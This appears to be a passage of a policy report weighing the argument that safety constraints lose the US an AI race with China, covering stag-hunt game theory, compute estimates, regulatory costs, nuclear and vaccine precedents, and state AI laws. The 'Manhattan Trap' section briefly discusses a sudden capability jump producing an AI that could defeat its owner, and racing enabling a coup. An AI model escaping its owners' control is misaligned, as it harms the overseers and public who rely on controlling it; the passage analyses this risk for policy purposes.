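A researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has justified staying in the race by saying that others would continue anyway. If that is true, the reasoning is valid in both games, so the remark isn't evidence of which one the countries are playing. Americans often give the same reason about China. In a stag hunt, two sides could go on like this indefinitely, each racing only because the other does.

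The two sides need little trust in each other to stop. If x is the probability that the other side holds back, the second table gives holding back an expected value of 10x and racing an expected value of 2x + (1 − x). Holding back is therefore better whenever x is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

But the low threshold also depends on the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival races. In the table, that country ends up only slightly worse off than if both had raced. Someone who fears permanent domination would rate that outcome much lower. If it were worth −100 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The game would still be a stag hunt, but few governments would hold back.

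### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's title refers to a proposal, endorsed by a congressional commission on China in 2024, for a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of the programme must assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for the country that is ahead.

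The first danger is war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. Good security doesn't solve this, because China has more reason to strike if it can't keep pace by stealing the research. China might not attack if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the American lead would be too small to give the United States time for safety work.

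Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a preventive war would follow. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think the danger of war would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

The second danger is losing control of the AI, and here the argument is more convincing. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because with gradual progress others can catch up or interfere. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and an AI that can defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. Aschenbrenner agrees that the jump would be very dangerous, so the disagreement is over whether a lead would provide enough time to deal with it.

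The third danger is that racing could undermine democracy at home, even when the reason for racing is to protect it. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could carry out a coup. A project developed quickly and in secret would also escape most public oversight.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could still have good reason to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. Building is the better of those two options, but Katzke and Futerman point to a third, in which neither country builds it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could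 lead countries to a moratorium.

Whether the third option is stable depends on how attractive it is to race alone, and the paper is weakest on this point. A country whose rival has really stopped can take its time, so its risk of losing control is lower than in a contested race. The danger at home may also not deter leaders who expect to be in charge. For both reasons, some leaders could value racing alone at closer to 12 than to 2.

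An agreement would also need checking. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal military secrets along with violations, but Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to check. With current methods, a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), for example, estimates the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images. Such images don't show what the chips are computing, however, and Katzke and Futerman accept that checks would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

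### How far ahead the United States is

Huawei's Horinger site is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

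National estimates also favour the United States, and they are better evidence about whole countries than a comparison of single sites. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at nine to one. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts it at seven to one. The hardware gap also looks likely to last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit its ability to expand.

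The gap in the models themselves is much smaller. Wang estimates that the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, reckoned that ten times as much computing power should give a lead of one to two years. One likely reason for the difference is that, according to Alexander, most advances quickly spread to the other side, or the other side steals them.

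A lead of six to nine months would allow Aschenbrenner's plan one six-month pause at the critical moment, with zero to three months to spare. That is a reason to protect the lead, but also to doubt that racing will ever produce the comfortable margin meant to justify it. After years of heavy American investment, the lead is still well short of the two years in Aschenbrenner's example.

Parrack's case for slowing down relies on computing power instead. As AI takes over more of the research, whoever has more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments, so a country with a large advantage could limit its pace and still recover. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times China's total. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI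 and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is also optimistic, provided Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

### What safety rules cost

Alexander also estimated the cost of the rules that American lawmakers were considering. The main bills would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed that a company would spend $25 million on the same work. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that GPT-6 was likely to cost.

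People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. Alexander added another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the loss is three to six days.

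Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that measuring direct costs is a mistake. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department burdens the business far more than that share suggests. Compliance work slows down other employees, may put off talented recruits, and tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008. Krishnan doesn't estimate the total burden, and he notes that Facebook presumably considers its lawyers worth employing.

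A higher training bill causes a limited setback, while a slower pace of work sets a company back further every year. A company that works 10% more slowly loses about five weeks in the first year and six months over five years.

To see how such delays might affect the race, suppose the final gap between the countries is equally likely to fall anywhere from a one-year Chinese lead to a two-year American lead. A delay changes the winner only if the American lead would have been shorter than the delay. The last column uses the invented values from the start of this report, 100 for a disaster and 40 for a rival's win, and leaves out the benefits that a delay postpones.

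| Constraint on American developers only | Time lost | Rise in China's chance of winning | Cut in disaster risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 2% | 3–6 days | 0.3–0.6 points | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Training costs rise 10% | 2–4 weeks | 1.4–2.8 points | 0.6–1.1 points |
| Work is 10% slower for a year | 5 weeks | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Development stops for six months | 6 months | 17 points | 6.7 points |

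These numbers depend on the assumptions, but the differences between the rows are large enough to remain even if the assumptions are well off. To be worthwhile, Alexander's package would have to reduce the risk of disaster by no more than a fifth of a percentage point, while a six-month halt would have to reduce it by nearly seven points. Even if Krishnan is right that the true loss is several times larger, the argument about China is much weaker against the package than against the halt.

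Some rules might even help the leader. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their models from theft, and tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. Krishnan doubts that this would help much, because companies already guard assets worth billions and Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had a much lower opinion of the companies' security and thought China could easily steal their key ideas.

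### What China is trying to do

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts somewhat weaker models until then. It hopes to win by using those models sooner in factories, robots and weapons. If so, a few days' delay in training the best American model hardly affects the contest. Rules that slow the adoption of AI by hospitals or small firms could matter more, and Alexander is more worried about those.

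Rendall and colleagues also find little sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of this story. Some of those people have a commercial interest in it, and interested parties have exaggerated foreign threats before, as with the supposed Cold War missile gap.

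Other evidence suggests that China may compete at the frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he believes in superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a national strategy of leaving the frontier to others. Krishnan argues more generally that the Chinese government is good at redirecting money once it sees a strategic opportunity, so its present lack of interest could end quickly. Aschenbrenner expected this to happen once China's leaders understood the stakes. The equipment at Horinger suits both training large models and running them for customers, so data centres don't settle whether China is pursuing the frontier.

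So the two camps disagree less about what China is doing now than about what would lead it to change course. One obvious possibility is an American crash programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race takes hold, and in a stag hunt racing would be a sensible response.

It also matters which race people mean. Krishnan says that if AI is an ordinary technology, losing would make the United States something like Europe, but if it is godlike, the loss would be permanent. China's hard competition in robots and electric cars is evidence of a race in ordinary technology. People who make the rival version of the argument often combine that evidence with the stakes of a race for godlike AI.

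### The conditions for a sound argument

For a particular constraint, the rival version is sound when these things are true:

- The constraint binds the leader but not the rival, and the time it costs is a substantial part of the lead.
- The rival is pursuing the same thing and would carry on if the leader slowed down.
- Coming second would do great harm that is hard to undo.
- The leader is more careful than the rival and would use its lead to make AI safer.

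A long halt by American companies alone, with no commitment from China, could meet all four conditions. If China's leaders came to believe in superintelligence during the halt, the United States might end up behind, with nobody safer. The testing and disclosure rules whose burden Alexander estimated fall far short of the first condition. An agreement that both countries could check would also fail it, because it would bind China too.

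The fourth condition gets the least attention. In the 2013 model, a leader with a bigger lead automatically takes more precautions, but a real company or government has to choose to. If it treats the rival as a reason to refuse every delay, it will never use its lead to take precautions, and the safety argument for having a lead no longer holds. A government that intends to use its lead this way could say in advance what test result, or what size of lead, would make it stop.

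## Earlier cases whose outcome is known: nuclear weapons and Covid vaccines

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, because Germany might get the bomb first. That gave them something like a condition for stopping. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb first, but almost all of them stayed on the project.

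The project is one of four older cases in which people thought too much was at stake to hold back, and whose premises can now be checked. Each case raises the questions of whether anyone re-examined the premises as evidence came in, and whether caution was really causing the delay.

### The German bomb

The fear that Germany would build the atomic bomb first was reasonable when the project began. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, was working for the Nazis. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been about as bad as a rival's win can be. On the other side, there was a general reluctance to create such a weapon, and the physicist Niels Bohr worried that it would lead to an arms race between East and West.

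The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence unit called the Alsos Mission to find out. The museum reports that two Italian physicists told the unit's officers a German bomb would probably have taken at least a decade, but the physicists had not worked on one and could only guess.

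Better evidence came in November 1944, when the mission reached Strasbourg. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, later wrote that documents found there were irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. So for nearly two years, until the Strasbourg discovery, the Allies had good reason to act on a premise that was false.

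Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, inferred from the Americans' slow progress, rather than from captured documents, that the Germans were unlikely to be about to finish a bomb. He had also heard Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of them had no moral scruples about the work.

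The security chief at Los Alamos made Rotblat promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official reason was concern for his wife in Poland. So the one scientist who had acted on the new evidence couldn't discuss it with the others.

Saving lives in the war with Japan may have been a sufficient reason to continue, but it was a new argument and had to be weighed separately. Japan's atomic research had not got far, so there was no longer a rival to beat. The argument now depended on how many lives the bomb would save compared with other ways of ending the war, and how much harm the arms race that Bohr expected would do. The change from deterring Germany to striking first was gradual, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, and nobody ever had to make the case for the bomb again from the beginning.

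### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then reviewed its whole programme. The main question was whether to develop a "Super" bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* includes the commission's memorandum on that question.

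The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) under J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the weapon. Six of the eight who signed wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it, because its power had no inherent limit and its use would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi agreed that it was evil but wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought existing methods would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

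The same report also recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and studies of how to expand the production of fissionable material, so it was not a plea for disarmament.

The six also answered the argument that the Soviets might build the Super. They wrote that American work on it would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The second point challenges premise 4 of the rival version, that it would be very bad for a rival to get ahead. They also made a weaker argument, that it was by no means certain the Soviets would have one within a decade.

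President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The bomb's advocates were right that the Soviet Union was developing the same technology. Soviet physicists had reported on the possibility of a thermonuclear explosion in December 1945. In October 1948, Andrei Sakharov began work on the "Layer Cake", a design that the Atomic Archive's *Sakharov's "Layer Cake," Design* describes as alternating layers of uranium and a deuterium compound. The Soviet government commissioned two designs on 26 February 1950, according to Goncharov. Truman's announcement less than four weeks earlier may have hastened that order, but it can't have prompted the Soviet work, which had begun more than a year before.

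Sakharov, who later became a leading dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and pressed on either way. This counts against Fermi and Rabi's plan, though nobody ever put it to the Soviets.

The advocates could not have known most of this in 1950, because much of the documentary evidence appeared only in the 1990s. They made a good guess based on the Soviet atomic test and a well-founded distrust of Stalin.

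The Soviets tested the Layer Cake in August 1953. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its yield at almost half a megaton. The United States had exploded an ordinary fission bomb of about that yield the previous November, so in this respect the committee's claim about the existing arsenal held up. The Soviets first tested a bomb in the megaton range on 22 November 1955, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

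The American programme took two years and nine months from Truman's decision to its first full test, in November 1952. If he had followed the committee's advice and changed his mind only after the Soviet test of 1953, the same schedule would have put the first full American test in about May 1956, some six months after the Soviets' own. In the meantime, the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs to deter an attack. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, made a fuller comparison in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the committee's opposition to have been basically correct. The estimate is rough, and someone who thinks the Soviets would have exploited even six months of superiority could still side with Truman. But the fact that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb did not settle how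 much it mattered to build one first.

Technical problems held up the hydrogen bomb, not the committee's caution, and the argument over whether to pursue it lasted three months. Work had gone slowly from 1946 to 1949 mainly because scientists couldn't find a way to study the reaction in the laboratory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Half a year after Truman's decision, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to tell whether any such weapon was feasible. Scientists didn't come up with the idea that made the bomb work until 1951.

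### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. With a lead like that, the Soviets might destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Critics of President Eisenhower concluded that he had to abandon his limits on military spending.

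In 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers. CIA analysts then noticed that the last digits of Soviet planes' tail numbers ran only from 0 to 4. The factory was evidently making planes in batches of five, not the ten that the estimate had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a paper collected in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that when the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

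The same collection compares an estimate issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence agencies' estimate | Air Force's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

There were signs of the error well before satellites could confirm it. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He saw that six tests were too few for the forecast arsenal of 100 missiles within a year or two, and concluded that the CIA had missed some. Over the following months the CIA reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

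Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building a force of the predicted size would take as many as half a million construction workers, and nobody could find them either. But spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, suggested that the missiles might be hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. As long as the missiles could be somewhere else, failing to find them could not disprove the estimate.

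The answer came from satellite photographs and a spy. In August 1960 a satellite returned its first usable pictures, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the missile force was practically non-existent. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), dated 21 September, describes a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still several times too high. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated about 50.

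The Air Force gained from the high estimates because more Soviet missiles justified more American ones. Convair stood to win contracts. Senator Stuart Symington, to whom Lanphier took his suspicions, was preparing to run for president, and Senator John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in the campaign he won. Kennedy can't claim ignorance, since Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told him the truth until he took office. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* is more careful about motives, and says it is hard to prove that the Air Force or the Democrats knew better, though both benefited from the inflated figures.

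The most accurate forecasts, though, came from the Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money and so had a motive to play down Soviet missiles. They predicted about 50 for mid-1961. Kaplan reports that others dismissed these numbers partly because the motive was so obvious. A service's interest in the answer was a reason to check its estimate, but it didn't show which estimate was too high.

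Part of the gap arose because critics compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build, which the agencies had estimated for years, with the number the Americans planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures were estimates of what the Soviets probably would do. Senators were suspicious of the change and wanted to know the reason for it. The new method was better, and it is easy to repeat the old mistake with China by treating its capacity to join a race for superintelligence as a decision to join one.

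Eisenhower did recheck the premise. In 1958 he had an aide find out what had happened to the missing bombers, learned how the old estimate had gone wrong, and felt able to resist the fuss about missiles. His job was harder than hindsight suggests, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about mass-producing missiles and threatening the West over Berlin as if he had them. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, asked how a president without good intelligence could safely announce that an adversary was bluffing. Soviet records now show that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage of it.

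Correcting the estimate had less effect than one might expect. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, told The Real News that when the new figure of four Soviet missiles came in, officials asked whether the planned force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was still adequate, which it plainly was. No one asked whether 1,000 might be too many, or whether the Soviets might now be willing to negotiate a ban on missile tests. Kennedy had said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to err "on the side of security", which assumes that building too many missiles was the safe mistake. But the extra missiles can't have looked safe to a Soviet government that expected an American attack.

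### Covid vaccines

In 2020 almost everyone accepted that delay would kill people. Covid had killed about 1.8 million people by the end of the year on official counts, and the true number was certainly higher. The first two premises of the benefit version of the argument were plainly true, and governments acted on it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

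Most of the time saved came from spending money earlier. A company normally studies the results of one phase of testing before paying for the next, and it leaves the factory until last because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, an American programme announced in May 2020, committed more than $10 billion to vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Moderna began its second phase of trials in late May, before publishing the results of the first, and its third on 27 July. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases into one continuous trial. Pfizer paid for its own factories, and the American government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded.

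If a vaccine failed, governments and companies would lose money and throw away the doses. No patient would be worse off. The step that did protect patients, a large trial in which chance decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo, stayed in place:

| Vaccine | People in trial | Trial began | Covid cases, vaccine against placebo | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | about 43,500 | 27 July 2020 | 8 against 162 | 11 December 2020 |
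| Moderna | about 30,400 | 27 July 2020 | 11 against 185 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | about 44,000 | September 2020 | 116 against 348 | 27 February 2021 |

The trials were worth the time because nobody could tell in advance which vaccines would work. The German company CureVac used the same basic technology as Pfizer and Moderna and tested its vaccine on about 40,000 people. In June 2021 it reported an efficacy of 48%, compared with about 95% for the other two, and later withdrew the vaccine. A government that had skipped the trials could have given millions of people a much less effective vaccine.

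There was a rival too. On 11 August 2020 Russia became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine for general use, after tests on 76 people, and named it Sputnik V. American regulators did not drop their own trials in response. Coming second in this race cost the United States some prestige and, as far as anyone can tell, no lives. (The Russian vaccine did well in a large trial published the following February, so Russia's gamble seems to have paid off. CureVac's result shows that it might not have.)

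The trials did come under pressure. In October 2020 the FDA asked for safety data from at least two months after the final dose for half of the participants. President Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the November election, called the rule a "political hit job". On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, and on 20 November, once it had the safety data, it applied for authorisation, so the rule delayed the application by about eleven days. The result might have come in October if Pfizer had kept to its plan to look at the data after 32 infections. After talks with the FDA it waited for more, and by the time it looked there were 94.

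More than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid in mid-November, and over 2,000 a day by early December, so eleven days mattered. But few people could have had a dose in that time. Pfizer had already halved its production target for 2020, to 50 million doses worldwide. By the end of December, American states had received about 12 million doses of the two authorised vaccines and had given fewer than 3 million of them. At that point, manufacturing and distribution were delaying vaccination more than the FDA was.

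Some safety steps did cause longer delays. AstraZeneca, which had one of the leading vaccine candidates, halted its trials on 6 September after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. British regulators let the company resume within a week, but the American trial stayed closed until 23 October, nearly seven weeks after the halt. The difference suggests that some of the American delay was avoidable.

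### Would challenge trials have been faster?

Ordinary vaccine trials had to wait for participants to catch Covid naturally. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a quicker method, the human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate a small number of young, healthy volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part through a campaign group called 1Day Sooner.

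Supporters thought the large trial was causing the delay, because Moderna had a vaccine design in January and the world had no proof that any such vaccine worked until November. They also thought it strange to forbid volunteers in their twenties to take a small risk when doctors and nurses faced a bigger one every day. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who fell seriously ill, and that protecting healthy young adults might be weak evidence that a vaccine would protect old people, who were the most likely to die.

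A small trial also reveals little about side effects. If none of n vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 100 volunteers that limit is 3%, far too high for a vaccine meant for billions. For the roughly 21,700 people who had Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, the limit is about 1 in 7,000. Even the large trials were too small to detect the rare clotting disorder linked to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, which became clear only after millions of injections. Supporters of challenge trials accept that a large safety study would still have been necessary, but it could have run alongside the challenge trial without waiting for infections.

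Britain eventually ran the first Covid challenge study to find out how much virus to use, without testing a vaccine. Researchers infected the first volunteer in March 2021, about four and a half months after the government announced the funding. Of 36 volunteers, 18 caught the virus and none became seriously ill, which supports the campaigners. But the long preparation supports their critics. If a government had started on 1 April 2020 and worked at the same speed, the first infections would have come in mid-August and a vaccine result perhaps in October, about a month before Pfizer's.

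Campaigners can fairly reply that the four and a half months could have been shorter. Governments paid for vaccine factories before they knew whether they would need them, and they could have prepared the challenge virus in the same way. The ordinary trials also produced results quickly because of a huge autumn wave of infections, which nobody could have counted on in the spring. How much time challenge trials would have saved depends on how fast the preparation could have gone, and on whether a regulator would have authorised a vaccine for 80-year-olds on evidence from a few dozen people in their twenties.

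## The attempts to block state AI laws in the United States

Since 2024, opponents of American state laws on AI have argued that the laws endanger the country's lead over China. Many of them want preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Opponents have rarely offered a figure for how much delay the laws cause. By comparison, anyone could check afterwards how many days the FDA's safety-data rule delayed Pfizer.

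Some of the harms these laws are meant to prevent have already happened. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and in April 2025 a 16-year-old in California killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Both families sued. California then passed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Tennessee passed a law protecting musicians against AI copies of their voices, and Colorado passed one against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

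Other laws aim to prevent disasters that haven't happened, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills dozens of people. They apply to the companies that build frontier models, so they are the likeliest to affect a race with China. Three of them matter most here:

| Law | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, liability for failing to take reasonable care | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
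| California SB 53 | Published safety plan, a report on each new model, notice of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much like SB 53, with notice of incidents within 72 hours | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models they directly controlled. They would also have needed a way to turn those models off (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon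 Valley*, 2024).

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, in a letter that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal policy should protect America's edge in AI. The state's Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber, made a more local version of the argument, saying the bill would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at tremendous risk. This concern applies to competition from other states, such as Texas, as much as to competition from China.

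In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that the law could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He didn't mention China. His worry about curtailing useful innovation is a mild form of the benefit version of the argument. But he rejected the idea that California should leave national security risks alone, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

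Newsom's objections conflict, because if small models are dangerous too, the law should be broader, while his complaint about basic tasks calls for a narrower one. Senator Wiener's office made a similar criticism and added that the veto left only voluntary commitments from developers, which nobody could enforce. Industry pressure may have influenced Newsom more than his message suggests, but the reasons he gave concern the design of one bill, so he could sign a different bill later without contradicting himself.

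### OpenAI's request and the ten-year moratorium

On 13 March 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. He wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states could more easily enforce their laws against American companies than against Chinese ones. He asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. In return, companies could join a "purely voluntary" federal partnership, in which the government would help test models and share classified intelligence about threats. Participants would be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

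Lehane was right about enforcement. A Chinese company with no office in California has little to fear from the state's attorney general, and it can publish a model for anyone to download. So it is plausible here that the constraint slows the developers it binds more than it slows the rival, which is the second premise of the rival version. But he didn't estimate how long the laws would delay those developers. The number of bills is a poor substitute for that estimate, because most bills never pass and many have nothing to do with how companies build frontier models.

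Lehane used the same argument about copyright, which protects authors' livelihoods rather than safety. American companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If they lost it while Chinese developers trained on whatever they liked, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could still have licensed some of the data. OpenAI had already bought licences from several news publishers, although it would be much harder to reach agreements with the millions of people whose writing is on the internet. Losing fair use might have hurt American companies badly, but that is a long way from losing the race.

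In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law specifically regulating AI. Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass this moratorium in the Senate, wanted to "outrace" China in innovation. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

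The moratorium would have blocked state laws on chatbots and voice cloning as well as frontier models, without putting federal rules in their place. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money to fit the Senate's budget rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for areas such as child safety, then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

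Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators rejected the argument about China. But the argument wasn't persuasive enough to save a ban that also covered protections for children. The argument had little bearing on those protections, because requiring a chatbot to direct a suicidal teenager to a helpline does almost nothing to slow the training of the next model.

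### The December 2025 order and the laws that passed anyway

Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, which he justified partly by citing a race with adversaries. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. Trump instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would leave state child-safety laws alone.

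By then, California had passed a frontier AI law. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Agreed changes brought it close to SB 53, so companies can use much of the same paperwork for both.

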